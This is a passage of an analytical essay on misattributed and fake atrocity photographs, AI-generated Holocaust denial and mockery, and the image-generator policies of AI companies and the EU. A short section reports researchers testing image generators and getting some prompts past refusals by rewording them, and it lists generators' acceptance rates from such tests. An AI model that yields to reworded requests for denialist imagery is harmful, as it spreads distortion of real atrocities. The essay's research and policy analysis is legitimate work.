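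A decade later Stalin's government denied that there was a famine. In February 1933 it barred journalists from travelling to the countryside, and nobody could take exposed but undeveloped film out of the country. Alexander Wienerberger, an Austrian who secretly photographed the famine in Kharkiv, got his pictures out through the Austrian envoy's diplomatic mail. Local people risked far more. Police in Kharkiv detained a man and his friend for photographing a bread queue and charged them with anti-Soviet agitation. Nikolai Bokan photographed his own family during the famine, in which one of his sons starved to death. Those pictures came to light only because the secret police kept them in their case file on him.

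Anyone who wanted to illustrate the second famine could therefore find plenty of pictures of the first. Holodomor Digital Collections' *Select 1920s Famine Photos from Ukraine and Russia* documents this substitution in a book by Ewald Ammende. The original German edition used only Wienerberger's photographs. The 1936 English edition, *Human Life in Russia*, dropped half of them and added others, some of which researchers have since traced to the 1920s. Misattributed pictures thus replaced genuine ones, as invented portraits of Holocaust victims do on Facebook today.

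In 1935 William Randolph Hearst's American newspapers ran famine photographs under the name Thomas Walker. According to *The Thomas Walker Affair*, the Marxist journalist Louis Fischer soon replied in *The Nation* that the pictures came from different seasons and that some dated from the famine of 1921. He also used Soviet records to argue that Walker could never have visited Ukraine.

Two documentaries by Ukrainians in Canada, *The Unknown Holocaust* (1983) and *Harvest of Despair* (1984), repeated the mistake half a century later. According to Queen Mary University of London's *The Holodomor on screen*, both contained groundbreaking interviews with survivors but also used images of Russian victims of the 1921–23 famine. Marco Carynnyk, who had gathered photographs for *Harvest of Despair*, later said that he gave the filmmakers a separate set for each famine and that they mixed them up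 during editing. He recalled warning them that this would leave the film open to criticism.

The criticism arrived in 1987 with *Fraud, famine and fascism*, a book by the Canadian trade unionist Douglas Tottle (Tottle, 1987). Its first seven chapters are grouped under the heading "Fraud". The first is about Walker, the second is about the Hearst press, and the third is titled "Famine Photographs: Which Famine?" The chapter on the famine itself comes eighth, on page 91, after more than eighty pages accusing the people who wrote about it of dishonesty.

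Tottle accepts that there was a famine and blames it on bad weather, sabotage and hoarding as well as mistakes in Soviet policy. He treats the charge that the Soviet government planned the deaths as a myth that Nazi propagandists began. Historians still debate whether Stalin's government deliberately targeted Ukrainians, so doubting the word "genocide" is not in itself denial. Tottle's book goes further by presenting the accusation as a hoax and excusing the government that took the grain, which makes it both distortion of the famine and denial of the genocide.

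The Cato Institute's *Holodomor 90 Years Later* describes Tottle's book as part of a Soviet effort to counter bad publicity, and says the text was probably a Soviet compilation published under his name. An international commission of inquiry into the famine examined the book in 1988. The commission's president, Jacob Sundberg, concluded that some of the book's material could only have come with official Soviet help. He also found that Moscow had known about the famine "from the bottom to the top" and had gone to great lengths to hide it.

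The critics had a point about the photographs, though, and it still holds. *Photos from other famines attributed to the Holodomor* identifies thirteen pictures commonly used for the famine of 1932–33. Twelve date from 1921–23, and eight of those show places in Russia. The thirteenth comes from Madras in the 1870s. *Image substitutes and visual fake history*, a study of Instagram posts tagged #holodomor between 2012 and 2018, found pictures of other Soviet famines, South Asian famines and the Holocaust. In *Don't be fooled*, the Ukrainian fact-checkers at Behind the News were still correcting the misuse of a family portrait from 1921 or 1922, which they blamed on people saving the first image that Google returns.

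These photographs all show real victims, and when correctly dated they are good evidence of the famine they show. A 1989 Ukrainian documentary, *33rd. Witnesses' Testimonies*, identified the early pictures correctly, so deniers had no false attribution to expose. It opens with images from 1921, explains that photographers recorded that famine but not the one in 1933, and then turns to eyewitnesses.

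### The exhibition that closed over its captions

From March 1995 the Hamburg Institute for Social Research toured 33 German and Austrian cities with an exhibition on the crimes of the Wehrmacht, Nazi Germany's regular armed forces. Many people still believed that the SS and other special units had done the killing and that ordinary soldiers had taken no part. More than 850,000 people saw the exhibition, which used 1,433 photographs to challenge that belief. Of the photographs, 735 were small portraits of the victims of a mass shooting in Serbia. Germans and Austrians had taken all the others, and about 80% of those were soldiers' private snapshots.

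*„Und an den Fotos entzündete sich die Kritik“* (Arani 2002), a study of the controversy by a specialist in historical photographs, describes the captions as often careless, seldom explaining who had taken a picture or how it had survived. In 1999 two historians challenged the captions in respected German journals. Bogdan Musial argued that at least nine pictures showed victims of the NKVD, the Soviet secret police. Krisztián Ungváry counted Wehrmacht soldiers as the perpetrators in only 10% of the photographs of cruelty. Arani objects that this count mixed what the pictures show with what Ungváry knew, or thought he knew, from other sources.

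The far right was delighted. Dietl (1999), in *Im Zweifel für die Wehrmacht*, quotes Rolf Schlierer, leader of the Republikaner party, praising Musial for having more courage than most German historians. In November 1999 the institute's director, Jan Philipp Reemtsma, withdrew the exhibition and asked a commission of eight historians to examine it. They reported a year later:

| Question | The commission's finding |
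|---|---|
| Did any pictures show Soviet crimes? | Two demonstrably showed victims of the NKVD |
| Did any show crimes by other armies? | About a dozen showed crimes by Hungarian or Finnish soldiers |
| Were there forgeries? | None |
| Were the exhibition's main claims right? | Yes, but the argument was too sweeping and the presentation too suggestive |

The House of Austrian History's *1995* puts the total at fewer than 20 wrongly labelled photographs out of 1,433, or less than 1.4%. The Serbian portraits make up half of the collection and lower that rate somewhat, but it would still be below 3% without them. The commission thought that other historical exhibitions would have shown similar rates if checked as strictly. The curators made some of the mistakes themselves and copied others from the archives without checking.

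RFE/RL (2000) reported that the commission had found no basis for the accusations of forgery, but according to Arani, much of the public already believed by then that the exhibition contained fakes.

The accusations had also spread to a genuine photograph. It shows three men hanging from a gallows on wheels, and the exhibition placed it somewhere in the Soviet Union or Poland. Ungváry had found the scene in a West German picture book from 1964, where a sign around one man's neck reads "I am a coward". He argued that the victims must therefore be German deserters and that somebody must have retouched the words out of the exhibition's version. An Austrian magazine close to the far-right politician Jörg Haider repeated the charge and extended it to the Vienna archive that owned the print.

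Arani compared all the known versions and found that the retouched one was the copy in the picture book, which somebody had painted over with broad brushstrokes before adding the words. The Vienna print has the small format and ragged border of a wartime snapshot, and its sign is blank only because the photographic paper could not reproduce the contrast. A second print survives in a soldier's album. Another photograph of the same hanging stayed with the family of a Polish woman who had worked in a photo shop in occupied Poznań. An enlargement of it shows two lines of small writing on the signs, with many more words than "I am a coward".

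All of this took patient work with old prints, and the accusation had needed only a picture book.

The institute was much warier of photographs when it opened a new exhibition in November 2001. Its catalogue was more than three times as long as the old one but had 600 pictures instead of 785. Soldiers' private snapshots had largely disappeared, and about half of the photographs now came from the Wehrmacht's own propaganda companies. Arani considers the propaganda pictures a poor substitute, because their photographers worked under orders to make the army look good. At Topola in Serbia, the Wehrmacht murdered 2,200 people, but the propaganda pictures show an orderly firing squad and a handful of civilians in the background.

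### A genuine photograph called a forgery

Deniers do not need someone else to make a mistake first. One of the best-known photographs of the Holocaust shows a German aiming a rifle at a woman who is trying to shield a child with her body. The killing took place in 1942 near Ivanhorod, a village in occupied Ukraine. Someone mailed the picture to Germany, and members of the Polish resistance intercepted it while secretly opening mail in Warsaw. The back was marked with the place, the year and the German term for an operation against Jews. Jerzy Tomaszewski, a teenager in the resistance, kept the original.

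A Polish veterans' organisation put the photograph on the cover of a book in 1959. On 26 January 1962 the *Deutsche Soldaten-Zeitung*, a far-right West German newspaper, printed an article headlined "Beware Fakes" by Otto Croy, who was known for books on photographic technique. Croy claimed that Poland's communist government had fabricated the picture to incriminate Germany, and that the uniform and the weapons were wrong.

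A month later Tomaszewski and a colleague published a second photograph from the same source. Five armed men stand behind a heap of bodies on the same flat ground. One of them closely resembles a man in the first picture, and the handwriting on the back matches that on the first. Even so, the accusations continued in the West German press for more than two years. In 1965 *Der Spiegel* printed a letter from a veteran of a German police battalion, who confirmed that the weapons and uniforms were like those his own unit and the killing squads had used.

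Croy's charge could sound plausible even before anyone had found a fake, because the publisher was communist and readers knew communist governments made propaganda. Tomaszewski knew that the book served the Polish state's purposes, but agreed to it because he saw no other way to get the photographs into print. In the 1990s, critics of the Wehrmacht exhibition used the same suspicion when they hinted that its pictures of dead civilians came from Soviet propaganda. Visitors answered some of these critics by bringing in similar photographs from their family albums.

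### The liar's dividend

Croy had to explain who would have forged the photograph and why, whereas somebody making the same accusation today can just say "AI". The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the "liar's dividend". Once people know that convincing fakes exist, a liar can benefit from calling genuine evidence fake. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) applies the idea to trials at the International Criminal Court. A militia leader might say that footage of a massacre is synthetic, or a commander might say that somebody cloned his voice to fake an unlawful order. The claim can help the defence even if the judges eventually reject it.

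The largest test is *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025), which reports five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned from either a written report or a video that a politician had said something offensive or embarrassing. Some then read a statement in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation. In one version, the politician stressed how hard it has become to know what is true, and in another, the politician accused political opponents of a smear.

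Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes* reports that false claims reduced opposition to a politician when people read about the scandal in writing. In one of the studies, 44% of participants opposed the politician after reading about the scandal, compared with between 32% and 34% of those who also read the false claim. Even supporters of the other party were susceptible. The researchers mostly found no effect with video, although accusing opponents showed some signs of working. They also found that a fact-check could eliminate the politician's gain.

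In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) suspected that video offered less protection than the earlier study suggested, because half of that study's clips had been somewhat familiar to participants and people tend to believe what they have encountered before. They therefore showed people in Germany one of two genuine clips of little-known American state politicians slurring their words, along with the allegation that the speaker was drunk. Participants then read either a false claim that the video was a deepfake or an apology, and rated the politician's leadership from 1 to 7.

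| Experiment | Evidence | Compared with | Effect of the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schiff and colleagues | Text | No response or an apology | More support for the politician |
| Schiff and colleagues | Video | No response | Mostly none |
| Grohmann and colleagues | Video | An apology | Leadership rated about 1.2 points higher |

The two results on video are less contradictory than they seem. An apology confirms that the speaker was drunk, so part of the gap that Grohmann and colleagues measured probably reflects the harm done by confessing. Their analysis supports this. Participants who read the deepfake claim found the video more suspicious, but that suspicion accounts for only 0.20 of the 1.22-point gap, about a sixth. A group that saw the clip with no response would have helped to separate the effect of the apology from that of the deepfake claim. The experiment was also small,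 with 182 participants, most of them students, and it dates from early 2024, when far fewer people had seen a generated video that they could not tell from a real one.

None of these experiments used an old photograph, so applying their results on drunken politicians to historical atrocities takes some guesswork. A still picture offers less detail than a video and is easier to fake, so it may be more vulnerable to false claims that it is fake than the video results suggest. But deniers are not usually trying to save their own careers, and the events they dispute are supported by trials, archives and thousands of witnesses, which is more evidence than any single clip of a politician has. Pawel Sawicki reports that people already dismiss the Auschwitz Memorial's photographs as AI, so the tactic has reached Holocaust history, but his report doesn't show how many people it persuades.

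### What a rule about style could have prevented

In the Armenian and Ukrainian cases, the damage required both a realistic image and a lost or false caption. Nobody could have passed off a drawing of the crucified women as "real photos of real women", and the famine pictures did no harm while they were correctly dated. The Wehrmacht exhibition's errors were also in the captions of photographs that showed real crimes or real dead.

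The proposed rule would not have stopped any of these cases, since a camera took every one of the photographs.

The cases still give some support to the rule, because generated pictures pose problems that misattributed photographs do not. Once researchers had traced the famine pictures to Samara or Kherson, the photographs could again serve as evidence of what happened there, but a generated picture of Kharkiv in 1933 records no real event. It may also be harder to expose, because there is no earlier print to find, whereas researchers could trace the famine pictures through fundraising postcards and albums from the 1920s. Editors in the 1930s were also limited to what relief workers had photographed, while a generator can produce whatever scene the archive lacks.

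Of the older cases, *Auction of Souls* is the closest to an AI-generated image. It was invented but looked photographic, and its makers wanted to help the victims. A teacher who asks for a realistic scene of the 1915 deportations could start the same sequence with equally good intentions.

One objection is that deniers would find other pretexts, and there is good evidence for this. In January 1934, more than a year before Fischer exposed Walker's photographs, an American congressman sent the Soviet foreign commissar, Maxim Litvinov, a memorandum on the famine. Babij records that Litvinov blamed counter-revolutionaries abroad for spreading lies and forging documents. He had no faked photograph to point to and did not need one. Croy did not need one in 1962 either. The people in power at the time of an atrocity usually have reasons to deny it that have nothing to do with pictures.

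Deniers' audiences may not care much about technical proof either. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examined comments on a voice recording from the war in Sudan, supposedly of the army chief, General al-Burhan, arranging an attack on civilians. Investigators had found that it was AI-generated. Most commenters distrusted it, but only 10.3% of the comments mentioned AI. People mostly judged the recording by whether the story around it fitted their politics, and some who believed it was genuine still rejected what the post said it proved. If denial of past atrocities works similarly, keeping fake or misattributed photographs out of the record would persuade few committed deniers.

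That reply is stronger for committed deniers than for everyone else. Croy's charge was false, and Tomaszewski could answer it with a second photograph. Tottle was right that many famine pictures showed the wrong famine, so historians had to concede the point before they could argue about the rest. According to Queen Mary University of London's account, such errors weakened the two Canadian films and limited their impact, but this is a critic's judgement, not a measurement. Measuring the effect would require showing people a famous atrocity photograph, telling half of them that it is false, and then asking everyone whether the atrocity happened.

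## How generated images serve denial, whether realistic or not

Staged and misattributed photographs helped deniers because people had taken them for records of events they did not show. Generated images can mislead people in the same way, but they can also serve denial when everyone knows that a computer made them. AI-made denial and distortion falls into three main types, according to what the picture has to do:

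- False evidence would contradict the historical record if it were genuine. An example is a picture of healthy, well-dressed prisoners at a liberated camp. It works only if viewers think that a photographer was there.
- Mockery turns the victims or their murder into a joke. A cartoon can do this as well as a realistic picture, and often better.
- Sentimental invention adds rescues, romances and small kindnesses to an atrocity that it admits took place. It distorts the event without denying it.

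### Well-fed prisoners

In *Fears history is being rewritten with AI technology*, Wise (2025) describes a Facebook image captioned "liberation of the Auschwitz camp". Its prisoners look well fed and well clothed, unlike those in genuine photographs from 1945. Anyone who takes it for a photograph has reason to think that survivors and historians exaggerated the hunger. Richardson-Walden told Wise that such distortions give credence to deniers, and Jens-Christian Wagner of the Buchenwald memorial believes that the makers of similar pictures intend this.

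It is hard to tell from the picture whether the distortion was intentional, though. The page that posted the Auschwitz image also showed Nancy Green, a former slave who became the face of Aunt Jemima pancakes, as a white woman. A page that careless may have published whatever the generator returned. Makhortykh and a colleague, Elizaveta Kuznetsova, use the term "routine Holocaust distortion" for unrequested misrepresentation that results from how generative AI works. The proposed rule would prohibit the image of well-fed prisoners whatever the motive.

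A pencil drawing of the same scene would still give a wrong idea of the prisoners' condition, but a denier could hardly offer it as proof.

An early test of how easily generators produce such pictures appears in *The Fragility of Freedom* (Bricman, Jikeli and colleagues, 2024), a collection from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism. For one chapter, three researchers from the German organisation democ. gave 20 prompts to eight commercial image generators. Three of the generators blocked every prompt connected with the Holocaust or Nazi Germany, and two produced pictures too poor to analyse. The other three, Bing, Runway and Stable Diffusion, accepted most of the prompts, some only after rewording.

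The researchers took some prompts from the literature on denial. When they asked for children "happily playing" in a concentration camp, Runway and Stable Diffusion produced pictures of laughing children in everyday clothes. Nothing in either picture clearly identified the place as a camp, so anyone using it as false evidence would have needed a caption to say where it was. The children's faces were distorted, and some children in Runway's picture lacked arms or hands. In 2023 those errors showed that the pictures were generated, but later generators make them much less often.

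The researchers also asked the generators for a photo that made "a mockery of National Socialism", without specifying a distortion. The results were useless, and Stable Diffusion returned colourful forests and shapeless animals. They concluded that someone who wants to deny or distort the Holocaust must already know the deniers' stories. People can distort it by accident without that knowledge, as the page with the Auschwitz image may have done.

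### Cartoons, codes and jokes

CyberWell's 2026 study *AI-Generated Antisemitism* shows how much hostile material does not need to look like a genuine record. Analysts at CyberWell, a nonprofit that monitors antisemitism online, collected 307 posts from five platforms between January 2025 and February 2026 and confirmed that each was AI-generated and antisemitic. Of these posts, 98.4% dated from June 2025 or later. The full set had drawn more than 30 million views.

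The Holocaust was a theme in 66 of the posts (21.5%). These often mocked it rather than denying it directly, although CyberWell gives no separate counts for the two. Some were trailers for invented Disney-Pixar films. One TikTok trailer, with more than 66,500 views, shows Hitler as a playful cartoon character who kills the people around him, and advertises Zyklon B, the poison used in the gas chambers, as merchandise. Another, on YouTube, follows Jewish child prisoners trying to escape from a camp. The joke in both depends on making mass murder look like children's entertainment, so a realistic style would weaken it.

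Other posts use "6 million pizzas" as code for the number of Jews the Nazis murdered. In a fake segment of the American breakfast show *Good Morning America*, which received 162,300 likes on Instagram, reporters ask restaurant workers how long it would take to bake that many. The segment implies that nobody could have killed so many people. Bricman and colleagues explain that earlier deniers made much the same argument in the guise of scientific research. The pizza video is therefore both mockery and denial. A YouTube video with a Disney hashtag makes the same comparison, so the argument doesn't depend on looking like television.

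Codes and jokes help deniers evade platforms' rules. *Der Holocaust als Meme* (2025), a report by the Frankfurt educational centre Bildungsstätte Anne Frank, found hardly any open Holocaust denial on social media. Deniers instead write "271K", which stands for the claim that the Nazis murdered only 271,000 Jews, often in the comments under memorials' posts. If someone reports a meme, its author can call it satire. The centre chose its examples from its own educational work, so they don't show how common each form is.

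Platforms differed greatly in how many of the posts in CyberWell's collection they removed:

| Platform | Share of the 307 posts | Share of these removed |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram | 37.5% | 67% |
| TikTok | 35.8% | 88.2% |
| YouTube | 18.6% | 28.1% |
| X | 8.1% | 20% |
| All | 100% | 63.5% |

The figure for X comes from only about 25 posts. Across all the platforms, moderators removed 87.3% of the posts that explicitly glorified, justified or called for violence against Jews, but often only after many people had seen them. The posts that stayed up were mostly coded or humorous, and on YouTube most of them mocked the Holocaust or showed Jews as greedy. Existing rules against hate therefore seem to work least well against mockery, which a rule about style would also mostly allow.

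CyberWell's collection cannot show how much AI-made Holocaust content is mockery, because its analysts searched for antisemitic keywords and kept only what they judged antisemitic. They would normally have left out a picture of a violinist at Auschwitz. The study also does not sort its 307 posts by visual style, and some of them are videos set to AI-generated songs.

Image generators could produce cartoons mocking the Holocaust well before 2025. Researchers at democ. asked Microsoft's Bing for an image of Pepe, a cartoon frog popular with the far right, in a German labour camp. The result showed the frog in something like a Nazi commander's uniform, in front of a building that resembled the gate at Birkenau. It also included Wojak, a second meme character the prompt had not mentioned. Two weeks later Bing refused the same prompt.

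Video generators were still accepting many hateful requests in 2025. Between August and October of that year, analysts at the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that fights antisemitism, gave 50 prompts to four of them. ADL's *Innovative AI Video Generators Produce Antisemitic, Hateful and Violent Outputs* reports that the tools made a video at least 40% of the time. That is the rate for the strictest of the four:

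| Video generator | Prompts refused | Prompts that produced a video |
|---|---|---|
| Sora 2 (OpenAI) | 30 | 20 (40%) |
| Veo 3 (Google) | 10 | 40 (80%) |
| Character-3 (Hedra) | 2 | 48 (96%) |
| Sora 1 (OpenAI) | 0 | 50 (100%) |

Together, the four tools produced videos for 158 of 200 requests, or 79%. The prompts covered Holocaust denial, conspiracy theories, extremist slogans and references to mass shooters, but ADL gives no separate result for denial. The results apply to the tools as they were in autumn 2025, and OpenAI discontinued Sora in March 2026.

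Several of the videos ADL describes had a drawn style. All four tools made a cartoon of a child in a shirt praising 764, a network of online groups that glorifies violence and exploits children. All four also made an anime video celebrating two school shooters. Sora 2 refused some blunter requests, including one for a Jewish man with fangs drinking blood. The cartoons may have got through because of their obscure coded references rather than their style. Either way, a generator that treated a drawn style as a sign of harmless intent would let such videos through.

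### Rescues that never happened

Most of the posts in Possin's sample from the summer of 2026 are neither false evidence for denial nor mockery. Apart from comradeship, their common themes, which could overlap within a post, were portraits of single prisoners (30%), grateful people just freed by Allied soldiers (28%) and child prisoners (24%). Only 18% focused on the perpetrators, and 10% showed forced labour. Possin also found a clear preference in the captions for 1945, the year of liberation.

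The BBC found similar inventions a year earlier, including lovers meeting at a camp fence, a child hiding under floorboards and a baby left on the railway tracks outside a camp. People can make such pictures without having any view of the Holocaust. Fazal Rahman, who lives in Pakistan and earns a living from social media payments, did not know what the word meant when the BBC first asked him. He says he makes no Holocaust images himself, but he belongs to the same Facebook groups as people who do.

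These pictures show camps, hunger and guards, and encourage sympathy for the prisoners, so they are far from denial. Some of their themes are also sound. Prisoners did help one another, and memorials, like these pages, tell the stories of individuals because readers care about them. The pages distort history by inventing the people and choosing so many hopeful endings. Someone who knew the camps only from these posts would expect most stories to end with shared bread and a friendly soldier, but a great many prisoners died before liberation.

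Sentimental stories don't need photorealism the way false evidence does. As with the nurse at Ravensbrück, the caption could mislead readers just as well beside a drawing. But a photorealistic image also implies that somebody photographed the scene. The German memorials warn in their open letter that users increasingly doubt even authentic documents, and fake photographs of lovers at the fence can add to that doubt even when their makers mean well. The Auschwitz Museum, which Summers quotes, objects that such images "replace authentic historical evidence with fiction". A drawing is less likely to do that, because readers wouldn't expect to find it in an archive of photographs.

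### Do generators leave out the violence?

A generator can also distort an atrocity by making it look cleaner than it was, even if the person writing the prompt wants the truth. The most detailed evidence concerns a current war rather than a historical atrocity. In *Generic visuality of war*, Makhortykh and Bareikytė (2025) examined how Midjourney, an American generator, and Kandinsky, from a bank majority-owned by the Russian state, depicted Russia's war against Ukraine in March 2024.

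Each prompt asked for "a professional photo" of one of 41 Ukrainian cities and towns being attacked, occupied or liberated by either Russia or NATO. Makhortykh and Bareikytė included the NATO scenes, which were fictional, because the generators might have learned from Russian disinformation accusing NATO of fighting in Ukraine.

Midjourney produced a picture for every prompt, including the fictional ones, while Kandinsky produced one for only 51%. Kandinsky refused every request to show a Russian attack but made some pictures of NATO attacking. It also refused when Makhortykh and Bareikytė tried prompts that named Ukraine.

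The pictures that did appear often showed ruined buildings, but they showed few people and almost no dead or wounded. The attackers were largely missing too. Many pictures showed a city from above, as if from a drone. Russia had both destroyed and occupied some cities, such as Mariupol and Popasna. When a prompt described one of these cities as occupied by Russia, Midjourney mostly returned attractive views of intact streets and Orthodox churches.

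The audit is good evidence that the two models sanitised the war, but the prompts named cities rather than massacres or victims, which partly explains why buildings dominated the images. Both models have since changed, and the audit did not test how either depicts a historical atrocity.

The democ. researchers saw a similar absence in their pictures of the Holocaust. When they asked Runway and Stable Diffusion for a "German concentration camp between 1933 and 1945", both returned grainy black-and-white scenes of faceless prisoners between rows of barracks, with no guards. Perpetrators do appear in 41% of the posts that Possin collected in 2026, but those posts are gentler in other ways. When they show corpses at all, the bodies are mostly abstract shapes or heaps in the mud.

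Refusing to generate images can also sanitise an atrocity. Makhortykh and Bareikytė warn that selective blocking can make war crimes harder to depict. Kandinsky's refusals hid Russian attacks, but it also blocked some requests for images of cities "liberated" by Russia, so the pattern was not simply pro-Russian.

The proposed rule allows illustrations, so an atrocity can still be depicted when a photorealistic image is refused, but the rule does not make the illustrations more truthful. For example, it would allow a watercolour of occupied Mariupol that falsely shows every church intact.

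### Which images the rule would stop

The rule affects each kind of distortion differently:

| Kind of distortion | Photorealistic version | Drawn version | What would need a separate rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| False evidence | Refused if it could pass as a period photograph | Allowed, but weak as proof | Fakes about recent attacks |
| Mockery | Mostly allowed, because few people would take it for a record | Allowed | Ridicule of victims and coded denial |
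| Sentimental invention | Refused if it could pass as a period photograph | Allowed | Invented stories about real places and people |
| Sanitised scenes | Refused if they could pass as period photographs | Allowed | Missing violence, victims or perpetrators |

The fake breakfast show is highly realistic, but it falls outside the rule because it imitates a modern news programme and nobody could mistake it for footage from the 1940s. The rule also doesn't cover propaganda that Makhortykh described to Wise, in which pro-Kremlin groups place Second World War soldiers beside Russian forces now fighting in Ukraine. The groups use the comparison to justify the invasion, but the mixture of periods shows that the scene is invented.

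Generated images can also serve as false evidence about recent events. After the shooting at a Hanukkah celebration on Bondi Beach in December 2025, a generated picture posted on Facebook showed one of the victims smiling while a woman painted blood on his face, suggesting that he had faked his injuries. The accusation depended on the picture looking like a photograph, but a rule limited to historical atrocities would not have covered it.

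Preventing mockery requires a rule about content or purpose, and both are hard to write. A ban on cartoon concentration camps would stop the fake Pixar trailers, but it could also stop a serious animated film for schools. A rule about purpose could not rely on what users say, because some posts in CyberWell's collection carried tags such as "#satire" or "for educational purposes". CyberWell therefore recommends that moderators judge the content itself and not only its stated intent. A generator has less information than a moderator because it may receive only one prompt, without the account or the caption that will accompany the picture.

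A supporter of the rule can accept all of this and reply that preventing one type of harm may be enough to justify it. A rule against fake photographs doesn't have to stop offensive jokes, since companies can forbid both. The rule would also cover a gap in existing policies. A picture of well-fed prisoners need not contain a slur, a swastika or any violence, so a filter for hateful content has little to detect. Meta said that the invented pictures the BBC had asked about did not break its content policies. Such a picture is harmful because it looks like a genuine record, which is what the rule forbids.

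The reply works only if the rule on style supplements the other rules. A drawn style should remove one reason for refusing, but the generator must still check the request for hatred and ridicule. If it treats "illustrations are allowed" as general permission, people who want a cartoon of Hitler running a camp will get one more easily.

Neither Possin nor CyberWell counted false evidence separately, so it is uncertain how much denial the rule would prevent. Pictures of well-fed prisoners exist, but the fake photographs in Possin's sample are mostly sentimental and probably made for money. The rule's larger benefit may therefore be reducing the number of invented pictures that give people a reason to distrust real ones.

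## How existing rules separate realistic images from obvious depictions

Companies, lawmakers and newsrooms already have rules that treat realistic pictures differently from obvious depictions. Few of these rules mention historical atrocities, but anyone drafting the proposed rule could borrow their wording. The rules depend on a picture's style, subject, purpose or likelihood of deceiving someone, and often on more than one of these.

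### OpenAI's policies on violence and realism

The closest precedent from a maker of image generators is OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), a safety document for the image generator added to ChatGPT that March. OpenAI generally allowed violence in artistic, creative or fictional contexts, but aimed to prevent "photorealistic, graphically violent imagery in certain contexts".

This restriction applied only to pictures that were both photorealistic and graphic, and only in "certain contexts", which OpenAI did not list. A grainy image of a camp roll call without any blood is photorealistic but not graphic, so the restriction would not cover it. Few of the posts in Possin's sample showed corpses or serious injuries, so even perfect enforcement would not have stopped most of those fakes.

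OpenAI used a different test for hateful symbols. Users could generate them in a critical, educational or neutral context, as long as the picture did not clearly praise or endorse extremists. This matters for atrocity images because an accurate picture of a deportation may need a swastika on a uniform. The company's head of model behaviour argued in Reservoir Samples' *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* that a complete ban could erase meaningful conversations. The test is hard to apply because the purpose of an image has to be inferred from the prompt. OpenAI admitted that it is "challenging" to separate harmful graphic violence from violence shown for creative, educational or documentary purposes. It decided to be more permissive in such cases than it had been with DALL·E, its earlier generator, while taking extra care with users under 18.

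The same document sets a stricter rule about style for images of children. At launch, OpenAI did not let users edit uploaded photorealistic images of children, and it built a classifier to detect them. The rule would probably have blocked edits to a scanned photograph of deported children, even for a museum. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content*, OpenAI said its rules were tighter for video than for still images because video adds realism, motion and audio.

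In 2026 OpenAI's stated concern moved closer to the proposed rule. Its *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, published in April, warned that greater realism could allow more convincing deepfakes, including "sensitive imagery of real people, places or events". The warning no longer depends on gore. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* repeats it almost word for word, and both documents state that such images violate OpenAI's usage policies.

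The policies themselves are less specific. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, have no clause about realistic pictures of places or events. They forbid deceit and using a person's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". The nurse at Ravensbrück is probably not a real person, so only the ban on deceit would apply to her picture, and whether it does depends on how the user uses the picture. The list of harms that OpenAI tested for Images 2.5 also has no heading for false historical records. A fake camp photograph with no gore or hateful message would fit best under "Other", which includes fabricated depictions of real people.

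### Google, Midjourney and Adobe

Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* do not distinguish between photorealistic images and illustrations. Gemini should not depict sensational, shocking or gratuitous violence, "whether real or fictional", although Google also considers educational, documentary, artistic and scientific uses. The guidelines also cover factual errors, but only those that could seriously harm someone's health, safety or finances. One of Google's examples is inaccurate news about ongoing violence, which does not include past atrocities such as those of the Second World War.

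Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), a separate document for users, forbids them to deceive others by claiming that a human alone created generated content or by impersonating someone "living or dead" without saying so. Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons.

Midjourney's *Community Guidelines* ban gore in every style, with no exception for education, and define gore to include blood, mutilated bodies and pictures of someone being shot. A charcoal drawing of the shooting at Berdychiv would therefore break the ban, but a photorealistic picture of well-fed prisoners would not, which is nearly the opposite of the proposed rule's result. Midjourney also tells users not to spread misinformation or intentionally mislead people about an image's "nature or source". The rule against misleading people would cover a fake archival photograph,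 but only once somebody passes it off as real.

Both companies' rules against false provenance depend on the user's intention, which a prompt rarely reveals. The proposed rule avoids this problem because it applies regardless of intention.

Adobe uses realism to judge how severe a picture is. Its policy for content on its services defines graphic gore as extensive blood, wounds or dead bodies "with an element of realism", and it ranks nongraphic cartoons as mild violence. Documentary, educational and fine-art material can qualify for exceptions. Adobe presumably considers realism because a realistic corpse is more upsetting than a drawn one. How upsetting a picture is has little to do with whether someone might mistake it for evidence, and a policy against upsetting pictures will miss the many fakes that are sentimental.

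### The deep fake test in the EU's AI Act

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has the most detailed test for likely deception. It requires labels and technical marks but does not require generators to refuse any requests.

The Act defines a deep fake as an image, audio recording or video that someone has made or altered with AI. It must resemble something "existing", such as a person, place or event, and people must be likely to mistake it for something authentic or truthful. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (July 2026) explain how to read this definition. They are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national authorities will use them.

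According to the guidelines, "existing" includes anything that could plausibly have existed, so the picture of the nurse can be a deep fake even if there was no such woman. "Events" includes scenes that evoke historical ones. "Authentic" refers to how the content came about and "truthful" to whether it is correct, and content that falsely appears to be either can be a deep fake. A generated picture of a real deportation could be accurate down to the uniforms and still be a deep fake, because it would look like a photograph taken at the scene.

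According to the European Commission, a high degree of photorealism makes a picture more likely to count as a deep fake, but "photorealism alone is not determinative". The person publishing it must also consider its message, where it will appear and what the audience expects, but whether they mean to deceive anyone is irrelevant.

The test considers the likely audience rather than an average viewer. If that audience includes children, elderly people or others who know little about AI, a picture may meet the definition if it would mislead them. This sets a low threshold on Facebook. But publishers don't have to consider copies that reach people outside the audience they could reasonably foresee. A picture on a museum's subscriber-only page can therefore fall outside the definition, even if a stranger later reposts it without its explanation.

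Two of the Commission's examples come close to the proposed rule. The Commission does not class an AI-generated cartoon of an existing picture of a historical event as a deep fake, but it does class an AI-generated video of realistic Holocaust scenes on public social media as one. The video also does not qualify for the lighter duty the Act gives to art and fiction.

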